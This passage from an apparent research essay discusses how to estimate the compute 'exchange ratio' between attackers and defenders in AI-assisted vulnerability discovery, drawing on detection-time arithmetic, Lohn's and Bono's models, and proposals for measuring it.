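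Time limits matter too. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones took about ten hours to complete 22 of the 32 steps. If a defender took five hours on average to notice an intruder, at a constant detection rate, a ten-hour attack would go unnoticed 14% of the time and a five-hour attack 37%. A larger token budget wouldn't help the attacker unless it shortened the attack or made it harder to detect.

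Lohn also considers what happens if AI speeds up both attack and detection equally. Each attack then has the same chance of success as before, but attackers can make more attempts in the same period. Defenders can partly prevent this by slowing down risky actions, for example by requiring a person to approve them or locking accounts after failed logins. Such delays use little compute, so a ratio of tokens would not reflect their value.

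To turn Lohn's model into an exchange ratio, researchers would have to measure how much compute it takes to add a layer or notice more attempts. Results on investigating past break-ins suggest that spending more on analysis can bring small gains, but the agents in those tests weren't trying to catch an active attacker.

### Are there any published estimates?

No one appears to have published an empirical estimate of the exchange ratio for AI vulnerability discovery. The closest theoretical work is Bono's "arms race ratio", which compares how much one more unit of investment helps the attacker with how much one more unit helps the defender. This is the exchange ratio for small changes in spending. In the illustration above, it equals D / A, or nine when r = 1 and the risk is 10%.

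Using Bono's formula requires measuring several quantities, including how much AI strengthens attacks and how quickly attackers wear down a defence. The ratio also rises as the defender invests more, because the attacker has more defence to undermine, so a figure measured at one level of spending might not hold at another.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research that found attacks to be about 1,000 times cheaper than defence. That research concerned attackers who hide new vulnerabilities in patches they send to maintainers, and automated defences detected only about 62% of them. The figure compares the cost of planting a flaw with the cost of catching it, so it doesn't apply to two sides searching the same code for existing flaws.

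The Shostack + Friends Blog calls for figures on vulnerabilities found per watt on a standard chip, which would separate improvements in models from increases in spending. Energy would be a better unit than power, since a search can run for any length of time, but either would show only how efficiently one side finds flaws. Measuring an exchange ratio also requires a second search of the same program after the first searcher has fixed the flaws it found, with both budgets recorded. Using existing models, one team could search and repair a program, and another could then attack it with several different budgets.
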